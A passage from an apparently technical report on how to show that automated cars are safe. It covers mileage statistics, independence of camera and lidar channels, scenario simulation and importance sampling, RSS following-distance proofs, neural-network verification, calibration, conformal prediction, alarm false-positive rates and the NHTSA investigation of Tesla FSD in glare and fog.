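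| 50% confident | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% confident | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

A single death has such a large effect because the 90 percent belief doesn't specify how safe a good car is. In the example, a good car's rate could be as low as one death per 10¹⁵ miles. If good cars are that safe, a death almost certainly came from a bad one.

The argument depends on 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is a very strong belief to hold before the car has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. But such a subsystem helps only if something triggers it, which may not happen if learned perception has failed.

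The method also lets an assessor give old miles partial credit after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, then moves to another or receives new software. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the change did not make the car less safe, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first city required, because the assessor no longer has a separate reason to believe that the car meets its goal.

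*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied the idea to a car tested in winter and then used in summer. With 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones.

The records must also include the type of each failure, because omitting it can make a system look better than the full evidence supports. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can regain confidence after enough operation without failures, but one who also knows the type of failure may never regain it unless there is evidence that even a good monitor sometimes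 fails that way.

### Multiplying two sensor channels

Another way to reduce the miles is to split perception into parts and test each separately. Mobileye, a supplier of automated-driving technology, uses one subsystem with only cameras and another with lidar and radar. It multiplies each subsystem's chance of missing a critical object to get the chance that both miss it. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, testing the subsystems separately can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

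This requires each sensor channel to be able to support safe driving by itself, so overlapping sensors are not enough. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that merging camera, radar and lidar into one channel provides redundancy but not independence.

If the channels really are independent, the system needs far less testing. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system misses at most 1 case in 100 million takes 300 million cases without a miss. With two independent channels, it is enough to show that each misses at most 1 case in 10,000, which takes 30,000 cases per channel without a miss.

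The correct calculation multiplies the camera's miss rate by the share of those misses that lidar also misses:

- If the channels are independent, lidar misses 1 in 10,000 of them, and both fail in 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 case in 100 million.
- If lidar misses 1 percent of them, both fail in 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 case in a million.

The combined miss rate is 100 times higher than it would be if the camera and lidar failed independently, even though lidar still catches 99 percent of what the camera misses. Testing each channel alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because each channel has a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in both.

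Checking that lidar's misses are independent of the camera's eliminates the saving in test cases. To show that lidar misses at most 1 percent of what the camera misses, testers need about 300 camera misses, all caught by lidar. If the camera misses once per 10,000 cases, that takes 3 million cases. To show that lidar misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the camera's misses, they need 30,000 camera misses, which takes 300 million cases, as many as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different calculation.

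### How often both channels fail

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between separate neural networks, on a scale from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (they always fail together). Pairs of networks trained on the same pictures of handwritten letters scored 0.71. Training them on different pictures reduced this to 0.58, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. Scores were somewhat higher for small photographs. Showing the networks a three-dimensional shape from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough to deliver the promised saving. These were simple tasks with high error rates, so the figures do not apply to cars.

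Evidence from real sensors comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same 187,544 objects from nuScenes. Their counts allow a comparison with what independence would predict:

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
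| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Across all distances, joint misses were more common than independence would predict, partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors. But even within 10 metres, they were almost twice as common as predicted. These were research detectors judged one frame at a time, and a production system should miss far fewer objects. Nobody can infer from errors this common how often two good channels would share a one-in-10,000 error.

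Some causes inherently affect both channels, such as a parked van that hides a child from both camera and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts independence as a reasonable assumption when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but radar still works. The assumption fails when software freezes or delays the data before the channels are combined, or when a calibration error shifts positions while every sensor still appears healthy. Two channels also provide no protection if both report the cones correctly but the planner does not treat the lane as closed.

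A second channel still helps. Within 10 metres, the two detectors together missed 5.2 percent of objects, a third of what lidar missed alone. But a developer that multiplies two miss rates should have to show how often both channels missed the same object, how many misses that figure is based on, and what caused them.

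## Searching for rare errors by simulation and by proof

Measuring a death rate on the road takes hundreds of millions of miles, nearly all of them uneventful. Simulation lets engineers skip the uneventful miles and repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. A mathematical proof can cover every case of a problem, including cases nobody thought to simulate, but only if engineers can define the problem exactly.

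### Building and running a set of scenarios

A scenario describes a traffic situation and how it develops, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van as the car approaches at 25 mph. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software on scenarios before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Each scenario begins with another road user doing something surprising.

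1. **Choose the situations.** Engineers combined types of road user, road layouts, signals and manoeuvres, and dropped combinations that lay outside the operational design domain or could not lead to a conflict. They checked the list against crash databases, recordings of human near-crashes and logs from Waymo's own cars. The logs showed that dense groups of pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd. Waymo uses hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong, for other dangers such as sensor failures.
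2. **Vary the details.** Speeds, timing and blocked views all matter, but nobody can test every combination. Ten values for each of eight details would already make 100 million runs, so Waymo picks representative ones.
3. **Run them.** Most scenarios use sensor data that Waymo recorded on a closed track. Engineers can then change another road user's speed or position to make the situation more dangerous. They generate the sensor data by computer when a scene is too risky or impractical to stage.
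4. **Score them.** The simulator records whether the car hit anyone and estimates the risk of serious injury. Waymo compares the results with a model of an attentive human driver, separately for 35 groups of scenarios, so that good results with cars cutting in cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians.

The set contained more than 13,000 scenarios, and the software met Waymo's criteria. Waymo also reviewed 419 cases from its road tests in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. In 106 of them, or 25 percent, the situation was missing from the set. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing situations, but a quarter is a large share to have missed after more than ten years of road testing.

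Scores also need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. That judgment may well have been right, but an examiner should ask to see such decisions, because they let a developer explain away a worse score.

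### From scenarios to a crash rate

Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so its results cannot be converted into crashes per mile. Estimating a crash rate takes one more step:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per mile × share of runs that end in a crash)

The figures in this table are invented:

| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | Crashes in 100,000 runs | Crashes per 100 million miles |
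|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 500 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 2 | 100 | 0.2 |

The software is 100 times as likely to fail in the pedestrian scenario as when a car cuts in, but cut-ins cause more crashes because they are much more common. The total of 0.7 covers only these two scenarios. If most real crashes come from situations missing from the list, the estimate will be far too low, however many runs it is based on.

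### Making rare events common

Importance sampling is a way to simulate rare events more often than they really happen and then correct for it. Each crash in the simulation counts as

weight = real probability of the event / probability of the event in the simulation

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 1 percent of those cases. The crash rate is then one per million encounters, so an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes.

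Engineers instead make the car ahead brake violently in half of all encounters. In 20,000 encounters, it brakes violently 10,000 times and causes about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is again one crash per million encounters (100 × 0.0002 / 20,000), but it takes 5,000 times fewer runs.

The method works badly if engineers make the wrong event common. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody suspects, bringing the true rate to two per million. The 10,000 ordinary encounters in the simulation have only a 1 percent chance of including such a crash, so in 99 tests out of 100 the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the remaining test, the unexpected crash has a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to roughly 100 per million. The estimate is correct on average, but engineers can't tell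 from a single test that anything is wrong.

*Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) cites earlier studies that used importance sampling to test how automated cars handle lane changes. Importance sampling is harder to use when the danger comes from several cars moving together over many seconds, because engineers have to decide which of countless moves to make more common.

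Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around the car to make dangerous moves when those moves were most likely to expose a weakness. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because almost every moment of driving is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they call the method "dense". They then used weights to correct the crash rate, as in the example above.

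The researchers tested the method on a real automated car, driving it on test tracks among simulated traffic, and reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That would reduce 275 million miles of testing to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The gain depends on an accurate model of how often human drivers make each move, because errors in that model cause errors in the weights. Because the traffic was simulated, the car's sensors had no real vehicles to detect, so the result applies to driving decisions and not to learned perception.

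Later work, including *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), built on this method. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that a learning system can search for another system's failures.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can also estimate whether an automated car would have avoided crashes that killed people. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all employed by Waymo, studied fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers left out crashes that Waymo's cars could not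 have met, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. They then simulated the remaining 72 crashes, replacing one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

When the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash (52 cases), it avoided every crash. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that obeys speed limits and red lights will rarely start such a crash if its perception works. When the software replaced the driver who had to respond (39 cases), it avoided 82 percent of the crashes.

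The researchers then compared the software's emergency responses with those of NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who, unlike any real driver, always has their eyes on the conflict. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. Its response is then simulated as braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and the best result counts. NIEON starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had when the conflict began, so it benefits from any earlier caution by the software.

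| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The injury figures are somewhat stronger evidence, because the software also did better in a case-by-case comparison. Both results come from testing the software on crashes that human drivers have, so they cannot show whether it would cause new kinds of crash, for example by failing to detect a wheelchair user.

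*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated chance of a skilled driver preventing a crash depends strongly on the driver model used. Suppose a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. With NIEON's braking, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 27 metres, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 38, so the crash is preventable only under the first model. Waymo sets NIEON's response time itself, and makes it shorter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. An examiner should therefore ask how the result changes if the modelled driver reacts faster or slower.

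### Generating what the sensors would record

Some simulators rebuild a street from sensor data that a real car recorded there. The images degrade if the simulated car strays too far from the real car's route, because the real car never recorded the scene from there. A world model avoids this by using a neural network to generate what the sensors would record next, given what the car does.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and its traffic, or set the weather by describing it in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded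 street and an elephant.

This lets engineers study rare events without waiting for a car to meet one. But Waymo's cars may never have recorded an elephant with lidar, so the model has to infer the lidar data from what it learned from video and from lidar scans of other things. Waymo published examples but no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor data.

### Errors that a simulator leaves out

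The main weakness of simulated sensor data is that they may not trigger the same errors as real data. A perception network can react to details that people barely notice, such as the grain of a dark image or a faint reflection on a wet road. If the simulator leaves out these details, the network may do well in simulation and fail on the street. A world model is also a neural network trained on examples, so it may be least accurate for the rare objects that perception handles badly. Flaws in its output can also cause perception errors that would never occur in reality.

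Running more simulations does not reveal errors caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. Suppose a network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 on real roads, and low sun causes nine in ten of those misses. A simulator that reproduces everything except the glare will show a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. Simulating a billion more pedestrians would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low.

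A detector's performance in simulation can differ greatly from its performance in real conditions. In the Beijing winter tests described earlier, a camera detector did far better in simulated fog than in real fog, while a lidar detector did worse.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye raised a further objection, about simulated drivers rather than sensors. A simulator might predict the crash rate of one software version almost perfectly but miss crashes caused by a new version. The new version might very occasionally make a strange move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, while the simulated drivers may not react to the move as real ones would. The researchers concluded that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car's driving decisions.

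This is a strong argument against using simulation alone to prove a very low crash rate, but a much weaker one against using it to find faults. Engineers can often check a simulated failure by repeating it on a test track, whereas they cannot repeat millions of simulated successes there.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with the same software and compares the results. The car drives itself and may hit a soft dummy. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator is conservative, meaning it overstates the number of collisions, but they do not report by how much.

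This check is useful but limited. Because the rule compares totals, the simulator could miss one real collision, report a false one and still pass. The tests use pedestrian and cyclist dummies, although 52 percent of Waymo's scenarios involve conflicts with vehicles. Even if all 70 results matched, under the 3/n rule the simulator could be wrong in about 4 percent of such scenarios.

Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. The scores for groups of scenarios almost always varied by no more than 1.5 percent for collisions and 0.6 percent for serious injuries. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but its results could still be wrong.

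Engineers can test simulated sensor data directly by recreating a recorded street in the simulator, running the same network on both versions and comparing the errors one by one. Suppose the network misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real recordings and 20 in the simulated ones, but only five of the missed pedestrians are the same. Although the miss rates match, the simulator has reproduced only a quarter of the real errors. An examiner should ask for this overlap as well as the two rates, and for separate results in darkness, glare and rain.

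### A proof about following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote as mathematics. The rules cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in, giving way, driving where the view is limited and avoiding a crash when possible. The aim is to prove that a car that follows the rules will never cause a crash, though other drivers can still crash into it.

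The simplest rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

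Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 5 for the rear car and 8 for the front car:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21² / 10 = 44.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
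4. The safe distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

In the proof, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so a gap that is large enough at both moments is large enough throughout. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again. If the assumptions hold, a car that always does this will never hit the one in front.

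More cautious assumptions require a longer gap, which is harder to keep in traffic. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to 34 metres. If it could stop instantly, the distance would be 54 metres, and in heavy traffic other cars would constantly cut into a gap that long. The proof doesn't establish which values are reasonable, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

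*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applied formal verification, or proof by strict logical methods, to the rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more about breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked than about how to drive. Software could therefore check whether a path planned by a neural network keeps the required distance, even if nobody can explain how the network chose it.

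### What happens when perception is wrong

The RSS proof assumes that the automated car has the other car's correct position and speed. Suppose its perception system puts the front car's speed at 20 metres per second when it is really 10. Following the rule with the wrong speed, the automated car keeps a gap of 29 metres, but the correct speed requires 48. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows, and the automated car responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows, the impact speed is about 31 mph.

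A missed detection is worse, because the rule sets no distance to a car that is not on the object list. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but repeatedly treated her as stationary, so even a correct rule for keeping clear of pedestrians would have relied on a wrong prediction of her movement.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately by relying on redundant sensor subsystems, which again raises the question of how often both subsystems miss the same object. RSS can prevent crashes caused by bad decisions based on correct information, but engineers still have to measure how often the information is wrong.

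### What can be proved about a neural network

Researchers can also prove statements about a network itself. A typical statement is that a network will still recognise a particular image of a stop sign if each colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. There are far too many altered images to test one by one, so verification tools calculate with ranges of values.

Suppose one unit in the network calculates 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool calculates ranges like this through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the tool has proved the statement. Otherwise, it may divide the problem into smaller cases and try each one. It ends with a proof, a changed image that the network mislabels, or no answer before time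 runs out.

An annual competition shows what these tools can handle. The table lists four of its tasks, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Input | Settings in the network | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 5 numbers | 13,000 | The advice meets a requirement over whole ranges of inputs |
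| Traffic sign recognition | Images 30 to 64 pixels wide | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to every pixel |
| Object detection | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | A much smaller version of a standard detector | At least one box still finds the object |
| General image recognition | 150,528 values | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The tools can therefore analyze some large networks, but they do not necessarily solve every task in the competition. A task's difficulty depends on the size of the allowed change as well as on the network. A two-megapixel camera image also has about 740 times as many pixels as an image in the object detection task.

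Proofs are also easier for networks that developers train to be provable, but this training can make the networks less accurate. One such network correctly labelled 83.5 percent of a set of small photographs. The leading tool could prove that the label would survive changes of up to 2 steps for only 66 percent of the photographs, and it reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on 6.6 percent. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design labelled 57 percent of the photographs correctly, and 35 percent provably so.

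The tools can be wrong. In the previous year's contest, the winner settled 2,575 questions, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample, without a recorded error. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three of the other six tools had 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They also found that an image could fool a network on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof for a car should therefore cover the arithmetic of the chip that will run the network. The tools may improve quickly, since two researchers using an AI coding agent built the 2026 runner-up in two months.

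Besides the problem of size, there is no mathematical definition of "every image that contains a pedestrian", so nobody can formally state, let alone prove, that a network detects all pedestrians. Small changes to pixels are easy to define, but they do not represent fog, an unfamiliar wheelchair or a person half hidden by a van. One competition task uses camera movement, but the shift is as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

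In another task, a second network generates images of a car at a chosen distance, and the tool must prove that the estimated distance is right for a whole range of these images. This comes closer to a useful statement about perception, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so someone still has to compare them with images from real cameras.

For now, proof is most useful for the software that runs after perception, where the inputs are a few numbers such as distances and speeds. If a developer says it has "formally verified" its car, an examiner should ask exactly what was proved, for what range of inputs and for which part of the software. If the proof assumes a correct list of objects, the developer still needs separate evidence that the list is correct.

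## Whether the system notices that it cannot see

An automated car cannot check its list of detected objects against the real street, because all its information about the street comes from its own sensors. It can only look for signs that the list is unreliable, such as a washed-out image or conflicting readings from two sensors. The person in a conditionally automated car may be reading, so the car has to request a takeover before it loses sight of the road. A driverless car has to slow down or stop by itself. A supervising driver should already be watching the road, but if they can see well through the windscreen, they may not realise that low sun has blinded a camera.

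### How a network can be confident and wrong

A blinded camera and an empty road can both produce an empty list of detected objects. Confidence scores don't help distinguish them, because a detector scores only the candidates it proposes, so a pedestrian it never proposes gets no score.

Objects that do reach the list can have high scores and wrong labels. Many networks calculate a raw number for each label and then convert these numbers into scores that add up to 1. If the raw numbers are 6 for "car" and 1 for "bicycle", the score for "car" is

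e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) = 0.993

The system would also label a horse-drawn cart a car with 99.3 percent confidence if the cart produced the same raw numbers, because the formula only compares the available labels with each other. An "other" label helps if its training examples resemble the cart. Ordinary training does nothing to lower the scores for images unlike any in the training set.

### Calibration

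A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all its detections with a score of 0.9, 90 percent should be real objects. Suppose engineers check 1,000 detections against labelled recordings:

| Confidence score | Detections | Real objects | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 0 points |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 points |

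The average gap, weighted by the number of detections, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 4 points. Engineers can close it by replacing a score of 0.7 with 0.6 and a score of 0.5 with 0.4. This recalibration makes the scores more accurate but does not help the system detect objects it missed.

A correction worked out in clear weather may also fail in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two relevant studies. In one, a detector was trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another. At its chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, recalibration made a detector's scores more accurate in foggy scenes, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear ones. The thresholds in both studies were set on data like the training data, so they don't guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions.

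A calibrated detector can miss most of the people in front of it. Suppose 100 pedestrians are crossing in fog and the detector reports 50 detections, each with a score of 0.9. If 45 of these are real, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the detector has missed 55 people.

### Comparing networks, scenes and sensors

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Suppose five of them score how likely a roadside shape is to be a pedestrian, and the scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their disagreement is a warning sign, which the average of 0.57 would hide. But running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one, and they can all make the same mistake, as separately trained networks often did in the experiments with handwritten letters.

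Engineers can detect unfamiliar inputs using the internal numbers of a single network, a method often called out-of-distribution detection. They record these numbers for familiar scenes, then measure how far the numbers for a new scene lie from them. A large distance suggests that the training did not cover this kind of scene. But the distance can be large for a harmless scene, such as a car painted with flowers, and small for a dangerous one, such as a white lorry that glare has blended into a bright sky.

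*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses a distance of this kind to correct the confidence scores of camera and lidar detectors. The tests used nuScenes recordings, both clean and with ten types of sensor corruption at three levels of severity. The corrected scores were better calibrated than those from ordinary recalibration or from sampling methods, a family that includes ensembles. The advantage held on corrupted data, which is encouraging, but the corruptions were simulated, and better scores for detected objects don't reveal the objects a detector missed.

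A second sensor can reveal some of them. If lidar detects a solid object where the camera detects nothing, one of them is wrong, and repeated conflicts suggest that a sensor has failed. In the nuScenes counts given earlier, a research lidar detector found about 72 percent of the objects within 10 metres that the camera missed. It missed the other 28 percent too, so those would have caused no conflict. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but low sun or dust may affect several cameras at once.

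### Conformal prediction

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction does. It turns a single prediction, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, into a region that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which for a 90 percent target could go like this:

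1. Engineers take 99 recorded pedestrians that the network did not train on and measure how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's true position.
2. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and pick number k = (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
3. On the road, the software draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new prediction.

If the new pedestrian is like the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of lying within the circle. In general,

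P(the true answer is in the region) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the engineers accept, here 0.1. The argument works for any network, however bad, although a bad one needs larger circles.

Conformal prediction assumes that the recorded cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that this is weaker than the usual statistical assumption of independent cases from one source. The assumption still fails if the recordings come from summer and the car is driving in snow. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) states that under distribution shift, the region may contain the true answer less often than promised.

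Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If eight in nine cases occur by day and the circles are right in 95 percent of those, they can be right in only 50 percent of the night cases and still reach 90 percent overall.

Tests on traffic data give mixed evidence about how much shift matters. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) used nuScenes traffic moving slower than 5 metres per second (11 mph) to set regions meant to contain the true path 90 percent of the time. The regions contained it in 89.7 percent of slow cases and 99.8 percent of faster ones. Faster vehicles drove straighter and were easier to predict, so the regions were larger than they needed to be. Regions set on fast traffic might well be too small for slow traffic. The paper also reports 90.9 percent for pedestrians in places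 that the network had not trained on, but it used half of the data from those places to set the regions, which removes most of the shift.

For object detection, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that changes in weather, lighting or sensors may break the assumption, and reports the effects when a detector trained on one driving dataset is applied to another. The method also builds its regions from boxes that the detector has already chosen, so a pedestrian without a box gets no region.

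Most proposed repairs give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new conditions, while others enlarge the regions. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method missed its target in some test environments. A version designed for the worst of the known environments met the target in all of them, but its regions were far larger than necessary. On a road, regions that large could leave the planner with no free path between two pedestrians. These repairs also need data from the new conditions, or a list of conditions that includes them, so they offer little protection against a kind of glare that nobody recorded.

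### When nearly every alarm is false

Whatever method it uses, a monitor has to turn its measurements into a decision to raise an alarm or stay silent. Suppose that dangerous degradation occurs in 1 minute of every 10,000. A monitor catches 99 percent of these minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal ones. Over a million minutes of driving:

| | Minutes | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
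| Dangerous degradation | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, about 1 in 100. The monitor is good, but normal minutes are so common that 1 percent of them far outnumber the dangerous ones.

Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and a correct one every five or six months. After a hundred false alarms, that driver will probably check the road less carefully or switch the system off. The developer then has a reason to make the alarm quieter or raise its threshold, and either change makes the driver more likely to miss a real problem.

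False alarms cause different problems in a driverless car, which has no driver to ignore them. If 4,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, this monitor would produce about 24,000 false alarms daily. A car that stopped for each one would block traffic and risk being hit from behind. Remote staff could check each alarm in a minute, or 400 hours of work a day in total, but fog would trigger alarms in many cars at once. Waymo had a similar surge in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco led its cars to request confirmation before crossing intersections. Staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections.

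Several changes can improve the odds:

- **Require two monitors to agree.** If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 normal minutes and the pair still catches 98 percent of dangerous ones, so about half of all alarms are right. Shared errors would shrink this gain.
- **Wait for the signal to last.** This removes brief false alarms, but at 45 mph a car travels 60 metres in a three-second wait.
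- **Take the conditions into account.** On a foggy road where 1 minute in 100 is dangerous, the original monitor is already right half the time.
- **Respond mildly at first.** Slowing from 45 to 35 mph for a minute costs about 13 seconds and shortens the braking distance by 40 percent. A false alarm then does little harm, unless the traffic behind is moving fast.

A developer that claims its system catches 99 percent of degradation should also report the number of false alarms per hour and what happens after an alarm. The 99 percent should include only alarms that come early enough to be useful. Alarm timing was a central problem in the crashes that led to the US investigation of Tesla.

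### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and the safety of that choice is still disputed. Tesla also sent its cars software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which the system was on as a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The car killed a pedestrian in one crash, and an injury was reported in another.

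On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, concludes that the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

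An alert just before impact is almost useless. A car at 65 mph travels 29 metres in a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

Tesla had begun to develop an update to the software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash happened. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The NHTSA summary that opened the new stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), still extends the agency's concern to the detection software "both as originally deployed and later updated", and adds six recent incidents for analysis.

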